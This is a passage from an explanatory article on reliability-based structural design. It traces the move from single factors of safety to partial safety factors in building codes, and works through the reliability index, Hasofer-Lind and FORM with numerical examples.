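# Reliability-based design and partial safety factors in structural codes

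## Structural checks and the single factor of safety

A structural code is a set of rules for designing buildings, bridges and similar works. Because nobody knows exactly what loads a structure will face or how strong it will be once built, codes usually require surplus strength. Engineers long set this surplus with a single number, the factor of safety. Most modern codes instead use several partial safety factors, also called partial factors, each covering one source of uncertainty. In reliability-based design, code writers calculate these factors so that the probability of failure is close to a target stated in advance.

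The code committee deals with the probabilities, and the designer compares two numbers. In 1980 the US National Bureau of Standards published *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, a report by four engineers that shaped American codes. It states firmly that the designer works with finished factors and never has to think about probabilities as such.

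### One beam under snow

*On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) sets out the comparison for a beam that carries snow. Records give the greatest snow depth of each winter, such as 540 mm in one and 700 mm in another, and a statistical model uses these records to estimate a design depth of 950 mm. A structural calculation converts the weight of that snow into a bending moment of 9.5 kN·m (force times distance, a measure of how hard a load bends a member). This moment is the load effect, which is the force, moment or stress that the loads produce in a member.

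The other number, the resistance, starts from tests. Similar beams broke at bending stresses such as 71 and 75 N/mm², and a statistical model sets the strength to rely on at 65 N/mm². For the planned beam, which is 100 mm square, beam theory converts this strength to a moment of 10.8 kN·m. Since 9.5 is less than 10.8, the beam passes.

Each structural check covers only one limit state, which is a condition beyond which a structure no longer does what its owner requires of it. Collapse and the breaking of a member are ultimate limit states, and excessive deflection, cracking and vibration are serviceability limit states. Codes allow a higher chance of serviceability failures because they rarely kill anyone. Designers usually start with strength, but the National Bureau of Standards report notes that for a water tank they may well start with leakage.

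The 950 mm and the 65 N/mm² are characteristic values, the specified values from which a check starts. They lie on the cautious side of the average. *Safety factors* (Beckmann, 1980) describes the British and European practice of using the strength that 95% of an unlimited number of tests would reach. For ground snow and wind speed, the American load standard of 1972 used the level with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year. Over 50 independent years, the chance of at least one exceedance is about 64%, so a characteristic value alone leaves too little safety margin.

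The safety margin a quantity needs depends on its scatter, which engineers express as the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For steel beams in bending, the National Bureau of Standards put the mean resistance at 1.07 times the value that designers calculate from the specified yield stress (the stress at which steel begins to stretch permanently), with a coefficient of variation of 0.13. The yield stress contributes 0.10, errors in the strength formula 0.06 and deviations in the dimensions 0.05. For independent sources, the squares of these contributions add, so the total is the square root of 0.10² + 0.06² + 0.05², or about 0.13. The largest source therefore dominates, and halving the smallest would hardly change the total.

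A partial factor allows for one such source. Suppose a code multiplies the snow load by 1.5 and divides the strength by 1.3 (round figures, for illustration). The resulting design values are a load effect of 14.25 kN·m and a strength of 50 N/mm². The 100 mm beam has a design resistance of 8.3 kN·m and fails the check. A beam 120 mm square reaches 14.4 kN·m and passes.

### Allowable stress design

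An engineer of the 1930s would have designed the same beam using a single factor of 1.95, the product of 1.5 and 1.3. Splitting the factor in two doesn't change the design when there is one load, one material and a load effect proportional to the load.

The older format is called allowable stress design, or permissible or working stress design. The designer adds up the loads that the structure will probably meet in service and calculates the stresses on the assumption that the material is elastic, meaning that it springs back when the load goes. Those stresses must stay below an allowable stress:

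stress under service loads ≤ strength ÷ factor of safety

The safety of the design then depends entirely on the factor. According to Beckmann, it took account of the estimated chance of overload, the variability of the material and "past design tradition". The National Bureau of Standards report gives the fractions of strength that several American codes allowed, and the factor of safety is the reciprocal of each fraction.

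| Material | Allowable stress | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete (1951 code) | 0.225 to 0.45 of its strength | 2.2 to 4.4 |
| Reinforcing bars (1951 code) | 0.5 of yield stress | 2 |
| Structural steel, stocky sections in bending | 0.66 of yield stress | 1.5 |
| Timber | 0.2 to 0.25 of the short-term strength of small, clear specimens | 4 to 5 |

According to the report, these fractions reflected the profession's feeling about how variable each material was. They do not show that timber structures were three times as safe as steel ones. Timber loses strength under lasting load, and a small, clear specimen has none of the knots of a full-sized beam, so part of timber's factor corrects an optimistic test result. Only the rest is margin, and the single number does not separate the two.

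Bruce Ellingwood, who led the work on the 1980 report, later described the practice in *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, published by NIST (formerly the National Bureau of Standards). In his example, the stress in a structure stays below 60% of yield, which gives a safety factor of 5/3. He writes that this figure was a value judgement based on past experience, and that "no one knew what the risk of failure was".

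Outside events could also change the factor of safety. Teichgräber recounts that the British factor for reinforcing steel was 2.0 in the early twentieth century. In 1939, when steel was short, the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.8 for steel in direct tension and 1.6 for steel in bending members. After the war, engineers found the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both. This was a sensible way to learn, but it could show only that 2.0 had been more than enough for the structures of the day, not how close 1.7 was to being too low.

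Designers still add a rough margin to precise calculations. *A history of the safety factors* (2011), an article in *The Structural Engineer*, remarks that computers now calculate loads and stresses to 0.01%, and that the designer then adds 50 to 100% for safety.

### The case for the old format

Allowable stress design had merits that its critics acknowledged. It is simple because the designer calculates the effect of each load, adds the results and compares the sum with one limit. Generations of engineers knew it well. Low stresses in service also kept deflections, vibration and crack widths small without a separate check, at least until stronger steels and concretes and lighter structures came into use after about 1950.

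Experienced engineers also used it "quite successfully for more than half a century", according to Beckmann. By his account, some codes had never stated that certain loads vary independently of others, and this caused trouble when a younger generation trusted the wording of the code over the advice of their elders. If he is right, safety depended partly on knowledge that experienced engineers had and the codes left out. This is compatible with Ellingwood's view that judgement works well as long as technology changes slowly enough for engineers to learn from experience.

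The safety record is weaker evidence for the factors themselves than it looks. Beckmann's table of risks puts a person's yearly chance of dying from structural failure at about one in ten million, against one in ten thousand for accidents at home. But he adds that most failures have causes that no factor of safety addresses, such as gross errors in design or construction, and that actual failures are about ten times as frequent as the calculated risks imply. A low death rate therefore shows that the whole system of design, supervision and building worked. It is little evidence that 1.7 was the right number, and no evidence that the same number protected two different structures equally.

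### Two roofs with the same allowable stress

Structures that met the same allowable stresses often differed in safety. The National Bureau of Standards report compares two concrete roofs that meet the same allowable stresses and carry the same snow load. One is a heavy beam-and-slab roof, and the other is a folded plate, a much lighter thin shell that gets its stiffness from its creases. The heavy roof is safer because a larger share of its total load is dead load (the weight of the structure and its permanent fittings), which an engineer can estimate far more precisely than snow load.

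The report gives no weights for the roofs, but invented ones show the size of the effect. Suppose both roofs have a specified snow load of 1 kN/m² and a factor of safety of 5/3. The dead load is 3 kN/m² on the heavy roof and 0.5 kN/m² on the light one. The heavy roof must then carry (3 + 1) × 5/3 = 6.67 kN/m². Subtracting its own weight leaves 3.67 kN/m² for snow, which is 3.67 times the specified load. The light roof must carry (0.5 + 1) × 5/3 = 2.5 kN/m², which leaves 2.0 kN/m² for snow, so it fails at twice the specified load.

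In the heavy roof, the factor of safety adds a large margin for the dead load, which varies little, so that margin can carry extra snow. The light roof has no such reserve. The report's coefficients of variation are 0.10 for dead load and 0.26 for the greatest snow load in 50 years. If the specified loads equal the average loads, the total load has a coefficient of variation of about 10% on the heavy roof and 18% on the light one, so the same factor has to cover nearly twice the relative scatter on the light roof. The report's own calculations for steel and concrete beams also show that the reliability index, which measures the distance from failure in standard deviations, falls as snow makes up more of the load.

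A single factor large enough for the light roof would be safe, but it would put unnecessary concrete and steel in every heavy roof. The next defect is harder to fix by raising the factor.

### Wind against dead load

Loads sometimes counteract each other. In the report's second example, wind pushes on one side of an upright structure. The material can take 1,800 psi (pounds per square inch) in compression but only 200 psi in tension. Dead load puts 400 psi of compression on the whole base. The specified wind has a tipping effect, which produces 500 psi of tension at the windward edge and 500 psi of additional compression at the opposite edge.

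The windward edge has 500 − 400 = 100 psi of tension, and the opposite edge has 900 psi of compression. Each is half the corresponding strength, so the design meets a factor of safety of 2 on both sides. If the wind stress rises by 20%, from 500 to 600 psi, the tension at the windward edge doubles to 200 psi and reaches the material's tensile strength. The compression at the opposite edge rises only from 50% to 56% of the compressive strength.

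The factor of 2 applied to the difference between two large stresses, so a small error in either stress causes a large error in the difference. If the structure were also 10% lighter than the designer had assumed, 12% more wind would be enough. An excess of 20% is plausible too. The report gives the greatest wind effect in 50 years as 0.78 of the specified value on average, with a coefficient of variation of 0.37. Under the report's skewed distribution for wind, the chance of exceeding the specified value by more than 20% in that time is roughly 8%. That is surprisingly high for a design with a nominal factor of 2, though the figures are representative of American sites and would differ elsewhere.

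The report adds that the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England "has been attributed to this cause". Three of the towers at this Yorkshire power station collapsed in a gale on 1 November 1965. Grace's Guide's *Ferrybridge C Power Station* attributes the collapse to a design that considered only the average wind speed over a minute and neglected shorter gusts, and it also cites the grouping of the towers. The two accounts are reasonably compatible, because neglecting gusts underestimates the wind, and a structure that relies on its weight to counteract the wind has little tolerance for that mistake.

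Poor construction does not seem to have been the main problem. In May 1966 a minister told the House of Lords that the committee of inquiry could not yet name the cause with certainty, but thought poor materials or workmanship were unlikely to be prime causes (Hansard, 1966). A fault in a design method, however, casts doubt on every structure that shares the method. After the committee had reported, a written parliamentary answer in November said that engineers were examining every tower of 250 feet or more, at some 31 stations, and might have to strengthen those at three stations besides Ferrybridge (Hansard, 1966).

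### A modern check

Partial factors deal with both defects by acting on each quantity before the loads combine. In the Eurocodes, the European structural codes, the full check has the following form, here for a member under dead load G and snow load Q, with characteristic material strength f:

γ_Sd × E(γ_G × G, γ_Q × Q) ≤ R(f ÷ γ_m) ÷ γ_Rd

E is the function that calculates the load effect from the loads, and R is the function that calculates the resistance from the material strength and dimensions. γ_G and γ_Q cover the chance that a load exceeds its characteristic value, and γ_m covers the chance that the material strength falls below its characteristic value. γ_Sd covers errors in the load-effect calculation itself, and γ_Rd covers errors in the resistance calculation. North American codes combine the factors on the right-hand side into one, usually below 1, which multiplies the calculated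 resistance.

Teichgräber explains that in practice the Eurocodes also merge factors, including γ_Sd in the load factors and γ_Rd in the material factor. This saves work but makes the factors' purpose harder to see. Beckmann mentions engineers who took a factor of 1.4 on a structure's own weight as an insult to their standards of calculation, because nobody had told them that part of it covered errors in predicting the load effect. The merger also raises the question of whether to apply the combined factor to the load or to its effect. For a simple beam, multiplying the load by 1.5 gives the same result as multiplying the resulting moment by 1.5, but the two methods give different designs where the load effect grows faster or more slowly than the load.

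The National Bureau of Standards report recommended load factors of 1.2 on dead load and 1.6 on snow. For the two roofs above, these give an overall load factor of 1.30 on the heavy roof and 1.47 on the light one, so the roof with more uncertain load gets more margin. Where wind counteracts dead load, the report recommended 1.3 on the wind and only 0.9 on the dead load, because the weight helps. The upright structure then has 360 psi of compression against 650 psi of tension at its windward edge. The net tension of 290 psi exceeds the 200 psi the material can take, so the design fails, although it had passed with a factor of safety of 2.

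## Separate factors set by judgement, 1940s to 1970s

Code committees split the factor of safety into separate factors well before they could calculate how reliable the structures were. Hungary did so in 1950, the Soviet Union in 1955, the American Concrete Institute in 1956 and Britain in 1972. The committees used some statistics, but set most of the values by judgement and by comparison with designs that had served well. A theory linking the factor of safety to the probability of failure predated all these codes, but it lacked data.

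### The failure probability behind a factor of safety

Alfred Freudenthal first published "The Safety of Structures" in 1945, and it appeared in the *Transactions* of the American Society of Civil Engineers in 1947. He argued that load and strength both vary. Beams made to the same drawing break at different loads, and the heaviest load a building carries in its lifetime differs from one building to the next. The ratio of strength to load therefore varies too, and in a small fraction of cases it falls below 1. A larger factor of safety reduces that fraction but never to zero, so every factor of safety implies a probability of failure.

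Engineers should therefore choose an acceptable probability of failure first and derive the safety factor from it. Freudenthal (1956) wanted the factor to reflect both the expected variation of loads and strengths and the economics of the structure. In a later paper, *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, he wrote that designing for zero probability of failure is as unrealistic as designing for infinite life.

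Galambos (1972), in *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings*, sets out the calculation for a load effect Q and a resistance R. Take a narrow range of load effects and find the probability that Q falls within it. Multiply this by the probability that R is lower still, then add up the products over all possible load effects:

P_f = ∫ F_R(q) f_Q(q) dq

Here f_Q is the probability density of the load effect, and F_R(q) is the probability that the resistance lies below q. The National Bureau of Standards gives a short approximation for moderate scatter when both quantities follow lognormal distributions, which are skewed and never fall below zero:

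P_f ≈ Φ(−ln(R̄ ÷ Q̄) ÷ √(V_R² + V_Q²))

R̄ and Q̄ are the means, V_R and V_Q are the coefficients of variation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the mean resistance is twice the mean load effect and has a coefficient of variation of 0.13. If the load varies as little as dead load does (coefficient of variation 0.10), the failure probability is roughly 1 in 80,000. If it varies as much as snow load does (0.26), the probability is about 1 in 120, which is about 700 times as high for the same factor of 2.

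Nobody could simply put Freudenthal's argument into a code, because the calculated probabilities depend strongly on the assumed distributions. If the same calculation uses normal distributions instead of lognormal ones, the first probability rises from 1 in 80,000 to about 1 in 6,000. Choosing between the two would take evidence about very rare loads and very weak members, and ordinary test programmes contain few of either.

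Max Mayer had similar ideas before Freudenthal. In *The theory of homogeneity of nonlinear structural systems*, Bakeer (2022) says that Mayer used Gauss's rule for combining errors to assess structural safety in 1926. Szalai and Lenkei (1992), in *Hungarian Experience in Structural Design Coding*, recall that engineers in Budapest knew Mayer's book well and put one of its formulas into a national code in 1950. Bakeer's claim that Mayer's views remained unknown until the 1950s therefore seems too strong, at least for Budapest.

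### Hungary and the Soviet Union

Soviet engineers stopped using allowable stresses in concrete design in 1938 but kept a single safety factor, which they applied to the load at failure. Its value ranged from 1.5 to 2.4, depending on the kind of failure, the load combination and the ratio of permanent to variable load.

The Hungarian instructions of December 1950 went further and used partial factors. For concrete, they multiplied the average strength of test cubes by 0.7 and divided the result by 1 + 3s, where s is the relative scatter of the strength. The divisor, which came from Mayer, is 1.15 for a material with 5% scatter and 1.45 for one with 15%. The factor thus depended directly on measured variability, although the 3 was still set by judgement.

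Most of the profession had reservations about the code. Hungary had issued regulations with allowable stresses only a year earlier, and I. Menyhard, the engineer behind the change, won approval for it by citing the Soviet example. In 1952, the scientific senate of Moscow's construction university debated a draft limit-state code, which opponents warned would confuse engineers and cause economic damage. A. A. Gvozdev, who had developed the method, pointed to two Hungarian graduate students in the room and said that Hungary had used it for two years without difficulty. The Soviet Union introduced its code in 1955.

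Each country had used the other as its proof of the method. Two years of use could show that designers were able to apply it, but almost nothing about rare failures.

The Soviet code had one coefficient for overload, another for variation in the material, and a third for working conditions. The third covered circumstances not reflected in test statistics, such as a member that behaves differently than calculated. Szalai and Lenkei came to regard such circumstances as the main difficulty. In their view, forty years of practice showed that statistics can handle only some of the quantities that determine safety.

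They also report that Hungarian and other East European codes generally allowed greater risks than the European recommendations of 1978, partly because the authorities had exaggerated hopes of saving material. The structures nevertheless performed acceptably. By the same account, however, designers often added extra strength to compensate, so this performance is not good evidence for smaller margins.

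Hungary's railway bridge regulations of 1951 divided the margin differently. They measured safety by how far the variable load could exceed its prescribed value, and required the same reserve in every part of a bridge. Under this rule, the heavy and the light roof would fail at the same multiple of the snow load. But the rule leaves no separate allowance for extra dead load or weak material. The railway used it for decades, then withdrew it because it judged that safety needed a wider definition.

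### Danish foundations and the European Concrete Committee

In Denmark, J. Brinch Hansen introduced separate factors into the design of foundations and retaining walls during the 1950s. He divided the two components of soil strength, friction and cohesion, by separate factors, using the larger one for cohesion. He multiplied live load (the weight of people, goods and vehicles) by a factor but left dead load at its calculated value. Leaving dead load unfactored suits soil, because the soil's weight both drives a slide and produces the friction that resists it, so a factor that increased the weight would exaggerate the resistance as well as the driving force.

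A. N. Beal, a British consulting engineer and persistent critic of the new codes, dates the serious development of partial factors to 1953, when engineers formed the European Committee for Concrete (*Limit State at 40*). The committee's 1964 recommendations helped to spread a format that Reese (1973), writing about the American concrete code, described as partially probabilistic. Engineers used statistics to set the characteristic values but not the partial factors.

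Britain adopted this format for concrete in CP 110, published in 1972. For the ordinary combination of dead and imposed load (the British term for live load), the designer multiplied dead load by 1.4 and imposed load by 1.6, and divided the characteristic strength of concrete by 1.5 and that of reinforcing steel by 1.15. Concrete had the larger factor because it is mixed or placed on site and can differ a good deal from the test cubes, whereas mills control the properties of steel closely. Imposed load had a larger factor than dead load because occupants can overload a floor far more easily than a builder can make it much thicker than designed.

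Designers did not have to change at once, because the older code, CP 114, remained current until October 1986. Its last edition was BSI's *The structural use of reinforced concrete in buildings* (1969).

### American strength design

The American Concrete Institute's code of 1956 allowed designers to size members by their strength at failure. Howard Simpson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained the change to Boston engineers that December. According to Simpson, in *The New ACI Code*, an appendix recommended that a beam without wind or earthquake load should have a strength of at least the larger of

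1.2B + 2.4L and 1.8(B + L)

where B is the effect of the dead load (plus any volume changes in the concrete that matter) and L is that of the live load. The first expression governs when live load exceeds dead load. Simpson's reason for the split was that dead loads are easier to predict.

The new method was more economical than the old elastic calculation. Where live load did not exceed dead load, it allowed the most heavily reinforced beams to be 54% narrower or 32% shallower. Simpson warned that weak concrete would now matter more. The formula's margins therefore depended on control at the building site, and the appendix required this to be closer, with no more than one test in ten falling below the strength assumed in design.

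By 1971 the check for a beam in bending had become

0.9R ≥ 1.4D + 1.7L

where D is the effect of dead load. The 0.9 allows for a beam weaker than its calculated strength R, and the factors on the right allow for overload. Dividing the required strength by the unfactored load gives the overall factor of safety. For CP 110, the figures below assume a beam whose reinforcing steel governs its strength.

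| Loads on the beam | American code, 1956 | American code, 1971 | CP 110, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead load only | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.61 |
| Live load equal to dead load | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.73 |
| Live load three times dead load | 2.10 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

The last two columns differ by less than 4%, although the two committees divided the margin differently. Both are also close to 1.7, the post-war British factor for reinforcing steel. Independent derivations would be unlikely to agree this closely, so both committees probably worked back from designs they already trusted. *Calibrating Partial Factors* (Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora, 2019) describes this as common practice in past standards, which often did not state the reliability level.

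### How much the American check corrected

The heavy and light roofs described earlier give a rough measure of the improvement. The estimates here assume that the specified loads equal the averages, count snow as live load, and use the National Bureau of Standards figures for the strength of steel beams. With a single factor of 5/3, the lognormal formula gives a failure probability over 50 years of about 1 in 5,000 for the heavy roof and 1 in 240 for the light one. With 0.9R ≥ 1.4D + 1.7L, the probabilities are about 1 in 3,400 and 1 in 600. The separate factors therefore reduce the light roof's risk from about 20 times that of the heavy roof to about six times.

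In this example, the larger factor on live load is therefore a correction in the right direction, but too small. The committee could not have known this from the format itself. According to the National Bureau of Standards, code writers had chosen such factors "more or less on the basis of subjective judgment".

The American steel specification of 1969 allowed a method that multiplied both dead and live load by 1.7 and had no separate factor for resistance. A steel beam under dead load alone therefore had an overall factor of 1.7, compared with 1.56 for a concrete beam. The difference came from judgement, and neither format provided a way to determine whether it was justified.

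### Beal's objection

Since *What's Wrong with Load Factor Design?* (1979), Beal has argued that separate factors gave designers more work without a demonstrated gain. In *A history of the safety factors* he asks how much of the newer system is science and how much "black art". As late as 2018, a contributor to *The Structural Engineer* proposed going back to the allowable stresses of BS 449, the old British steel code, and asked what was so wrong with simple calculations.

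In *Eurocodes and safety margins*, Beal (2018) also objects to the fall in the overall factor of safety, which he gives as 1.7 in BS 449 and 1.45 to 1.55 in its successor, BS 5950. The Eurocodes cite long experience in support of their factors, but he points out that much of that experience came from structures with larger margins. He is right, because a good record with a factor of 1.7 is weak support for a factor of 1.5.

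Beal compares reducing safety factors to tiptoeing towards the edge of an overgrown cliff. Many years may pass before buildings carry their full design loads, and by then engineers may have built thousands more to the same rule. The same doubt applies to the wartime reduction for reinforcing steel, since post-war engineers judged it after only a few years. Each successive cut also saves less, because deflection limits and minimum reinforcement increasingly govern the design.

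But a committee can split a factor of 1.7 without lowering it, so this second complaint does not count against separate factors. The first complaint overlooks that unequal uncertainties need unequal margins, as the calculations for the two roofs show. Nobody had shown that separate factors reduced actual failures, and probably nobody could have, because failures are rare and often caused by gross errors.

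After Hungary had used partial factors for four decades, Szalai and Lenkei proposed a return to a single factor, with adjustments for errors that statistics cannot capture. This factor would still range from 1.28 to 2.35, depending on the scatter of strength and loads and on the ratio between the loads. Their proposal would save designers some arithmetic, as Beal wanted, while keeping the principle that more uncertain structures need more margin.

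The evidence around 1970 supported the total safety margin better than its division into separate factors. Galambos observed that American steel buildings had performed satisfactorily since the first specification in 1921. But the full distributions of even common quantities, such as yield stress and live load, were still missing, and he thought engineers might never fully know the effects of construction imperfections. Researchers therefore turned to methods that needed less information, such as the code C. Allin Cornell proposed in 1969, which used only means and measures of scatter.

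## The reliability index and how partial factors follow from it, 1969 to 1978

In *A Probability-Based Structural Code*, Cornell (1969) wanted a format that would look familiar to designers and still treat uncertainty consistently. He also assigned coefficients of variation to "professional" uncertainties, such as workmanship, simplified analysis and assumptions about loading. Test data rarely cover these, so an engineer usually has to estimate them.

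The method measures safety with the reliability index, β. For a resistance R and a load effect S (written Q in the formulas above), the safety margin is R − S, and β is the mean of this margin divided by its standard deviation:

β = (μ_R − μ_S) ÷ √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

Here μ is a mean and σ is a standard deviation. The formula assumes that R and S are independent, so their variances add.

For example, a member's resistance might have a mean of 200 kN and a standard deviation of 20 kN, and the load effect a mean of 100 kN and the same standard deviation. The mean margin is then 100 kN, its standard deviation is 28.3 kN, and β is 3.54. If resistance and load effect are both normally distributed, the failure probability is Φ(−β), or about 1 in 4,900.

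If the standard deviation of the load effect doubles to 40 kN, β falls to 2.24 and the failure probability rises to about 1 in 80, although the ratio of the means is still 2.0.

### One member, five values of β

The member fails when R is less than S. This is the same event as R ÷ S falling below 1, or ln R falling below ln S. Engineers working on American steel design used the logarithmic version. Its index is the ratio inside the earlier lognormal formula for P_f:

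β = ln(μ_R ÷ μ_S) ÷ √(V_R² + V_S²)

With the first set of data, β is 0.693 ÷ 0.224, or 3.10. The index has dropped from 3.54, although the member and the data are the same. Other ways of writing the same failure condition change the index much more.

| Margin, negative at failure | β | Failure probability if β is converted with the normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| R − S | 3.54 | 1 in 4,900 |
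| ln R − ln S | 3.10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| R ÷ S − 1 | 2.24 | 1 in 80 |
| 1 − S ÷ R | 4.47 | 1 in 260,000 |
| (R − S)³ | 1.18 | 1 in 8 |

The trouble comes from how engineers calculated the mean and standard deviation of a margin that is not a straight-line function of its variables. They replaced the function with its tangent at the mean values, a step called linearisation. The last row shows the resulting error, using an example from Ditlevsen and Madsen's *Structural Reliability Methods* (2005). At the means, R − S is 100 kN and its cube is 1,000,000. The tangent to the cube there falls by 30,000 for each kN of lost margin, so it reaches zero after a loss of only 33 kN. The member actually fails after a loss of 100 kN, so β comes out at a third of its former value. More precise data would not help, because the factor of one third remains however small the scatter is.

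Even reasonable ways of expressing the margin, unlike its cube, can give different values of β. The National Bureau of Standards calculated β for a steel beam under a fixed bending moment, with uncertain yield stress and section modulus (a measure of how well the cross-section's shape resists bending). Comparing moments gave 3.97, comparing stresses gave 4.28, and the logarithmic formula gave about 5.25.

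This did not much trouble the first users, who, as Ditlevsen and Madsen explain, mostly compared similar designs using one formula. Galambos, in *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981), made such a comparison for a two-span steel floor beam. The logarithmic index was 5.6 under the allowable-stress rules of the 1978 American specification and 3.5 under its plastic-design rules, which start from the load at collapse. Each unit of β corresponds very roughly to a tenfold change in failure probability, so the gap is large whichever formula is used. But a committee that wanted the same reliability in steel, concrete and timber needed a value that did not depend on how each group wrote its equations.

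### The shortest distance to failure

Hasofer and Lind solved the problem with a geometric definition in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974). Abraham Hasofer was a statistician in Sydney, and Niels Lind was an engineer at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They described their format as "fully invariant under any change of formulation of the failure criteria", provided the change follows the rules of algebra and mechanics.

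The first step is to express each variable as a number of standard deviations from its mean:

u_R = (R − 200) ÷ 20 and u_S = (S − 100) ÷ 20

The origin of a graph with these two axes is the point where both variables equal their means. The member is on the verge of failure when R = S, which is the straight line u_S − u_R = 5 in the new variables. β is the shortest distance from the origin to this line, which by Pythagoras is 5 ÷ √2, or 3.54. Cornell's formula gives the same value.

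All five expressions in the table are zero on exactly this line, so all five now give 3.54. Their values and slopes away from the line differ, but these do not affect the distance.

The nearest point on the line is u_R = −2.5 and u_S = 2.5. In kN, the resistance is 200 − 50 = 150 and the load effect is 100 + 50 = 150. Engineers call this the design point or checking point. For normal variables, it is the most likely combination at which the member fails. If the load effect stayed at its mean, the resistance would have to fall by five standard deviations for the member to fail. A fall of 2.5 standard deviations in resistance combined with a rise of 2.5 in the load effect has a probability density about 500 times as high.

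Most real limit states have more than two variables and a curved boundary between safety and failure. The definition still holds, but the nearest point must be found by minimizing the distance. The first-order reliability method (FORM) then replaces the curved boundary with a flat one that touches it at the design point. FORM still uses a tangent, but takes it where the member fails, and the error near that point is usually small. If both variables are normally distributed, the shortest distance for the Bureau's steel beam is 4.26 in both the moment and stress versions.

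The distance β gives the exact failure probability, Φ(−β), only when the variables are normal and the boundary is flat. If the boundary curves towards the origin, more combinations fall on the failure side than with a flat boundary at the same distance, so Φ(−β) is too low.

### Variables that are not normal

Snow and wind maxima have long upper tails, and strengths cannot fall below zero, so normal distributions often fit them badly. *Formulation of Probabilistic Design* (Lind, 1977) proposed transforming the variables into independent standard normal ones, which extended the index to problems with full probability distributions. R. Rackwitz and B. Fiessler provided a practical algorithm. They wrote notes on non-normal variables for a working session at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in June 1976 and published a paper on combined random loads in 1978.

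Their idea was to replace each awkward distribution with a normal one that matches it at the design point, where accuracy matters most. The National Bureau of Standards used the procedure in eight steps:

1. Write the limit state as a function g that is negative at failure.
2. Guess a value of β.
3. Choose a trial value x* for each variable, such as its mean.
4. Replace each non-normal variable with a normal one that has the same cumulative probability and the same probability density at x*. Its standard deviation is σ′ = φ(Φ⁻¹[F(x*)]) ÷ f(x*) and its mean is μ′ = x* − σ′Φ⁻¹[F(x*)]. F and f are the cumulative distribution and density of the original variable, and φ is the standard normal density.
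5. Calculate the slope of g with respect to each variable at the trial point.
6. Multiply each slope by the variable's σ′, and divide the product by the square root of the sum of the squares of all such products. The result is the variable's sensitivity factor, α.
7. Move each variable to x* = μ′ − αβσ′, and repeat steps 4 to 7 until the sensitivity factors settle.
8. Find the β that makes g zero at this point, and repeat from step 4 until β changes by less than about 0.05.

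In step 6, α is positive for a resistance and negative for a load, so the trial point moves towards weaker members and heavier loads.

If R and S in the running example are lognormal, with the same means and standard deviations as before, the calculation can start from 150 kN. There, the distribution of R matches a normal one with a mean of 192 and a standard deviation of 15.0, and the distribution of S matches one with a mean of 86 and a standard deviation of 29.7. Cornell's formula then gives (192 − 86) ÷ 33.3, or 3.19. Repeating the calculation moves the design point to 171 and then to 172, where it stays. The failure probability is about 1 in 1,400, compared with 1 in 4,900 for normal variables.

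The result is close to the 3.10 from the logarithmic formula because engineers who chose the logarithmic margin had in effect assumed lognormal variables. The algorithm requires them to state that assumption but cannot test whether it is true.

The assumed distribution can affect β more than the choice of formula did. For its steel beam, the Bureau assumed a lognormal yield stress and a normal section modulus. Starting from a guess of 3.0, the algorithm gave 5.00 and then converged at 5.14. With a normal yield stress, β is 4.26, which means a failure probability about 75 times as high. The lognormal distribution raises β for the steel beam because it makes very low strengths rarer, but lowers β in the running example because it makes very high loads more common.

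For given distributions, the method is usually accurate. Elishakoff and Hasofer (1985), in *On the Accuracy of Hasofer-Lind Reliability Index*, found extremely good agreement in test cases that have exact solutions, though Hasofer was checking his own index and such cases tend to be simple. The Bureau judged the error from treating the boundary as flat to be small compared with the uncertainty in the data, except for strongly curved boundaries, which occur in some buckling problems. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, lists three possible problems with the search: it may never converge, it may converge on a point that is only locally the nearest, or the boundary may curve too sharply. An engineer will notice if the search never converges, but may miss the other two problems.

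### Partial factors from the design point

The design point also shows how to divide the safety margin between resistance and load effect. In the example with normal variables, the resistance falls from its mean of 200 to 150 at the design point, a factor of 200 ÷ 150 = 1.33. The load effect rises from its mean of 100 to 150, a factor of 1.5. The two factors multiply to 2.0, the ratio of the means. A designer who divides the mean resistance by 1.33, multiplies the mean load effect by 1.5 and makes the results equal obtains a member with β = 3.54, as long as the standard deviations are the same as in the example.

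The sensitivity factors determine the division. For two independent normal variables, and leaving out the signs,

α_R = σ_R ÷ √(σ_R² + σ_S²) and α_S = σ_S ÷ √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

The squares of the two add up to 1, so each square is that variable's share of the total variance. The design values are

R_d = μ_R − α_Rβσ_R and S_d = μ_S + α_Sβσ_S

With equal standard deviations, both sensitivity factors are 0.71, so each variable moves 0.71 × 3.54 = 2.5 standard deviations from its mean. The table shows how the division between the two variables changes with the data.

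| Case | Ratio of means | β | Design point (kN) | Factor on resistance | Factor on load effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original member | 2.0 | 3.54 | 150 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Load scatter doubled | 2.0 | 2.24 | 180 | 1.11 | 1.80 |
| Load scatter doubled, member strengthened to restore β | 2.71 | 3.54 | 217 | 1.25 | 2.17 |
| Original member, lognormal variables | 2.0 | 3.19 | 172 | 1.16 | 1.72 |

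These factors apply to mean values. If they are applied instead to characteristic values, with the 5% fractile for resistance (167 kN) and the 95% fractile for load effect (133 kN), the factors for the original member fall to 1.11 and 1.13, although the member and its reliability are unchanged. Comparing partial factors from two codes therefore means little without knowing how each code defines its characteristic values.

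Different sets of partial factors can also meet the same target β. In *Calibration*, Köhler (2020) designs a 6-metre beam for β = 4.2. The design point gives factors of 1.18 on strength, 1.10 on self-weight and 1.31 on the variable load. Factors of 1.05, 1.34 and 1.44 produce the same beam with the same β, as do infinitely many other sets.

The differences appear when one set of factors has to cover many beams. As the span grows, self-weight contributes more of the bending moment, and factors that suit 6 metres no longer give a β of exactly 4.2. Köhler searched for the factors that kept β closest to the target over a range of spans. The squared deviations from the target added up to 0.026 with three partial factors and 1.88 with a single factor of safety, because changing the single factor shifts every β up or down together. This answers part of Beal's complaint that separate factors brought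 no demonstrated gain. However, Köhler showed a gain only in calculated reliability, using a teaching example rather than records of failures.

### Why codes fix the sensitivity factors

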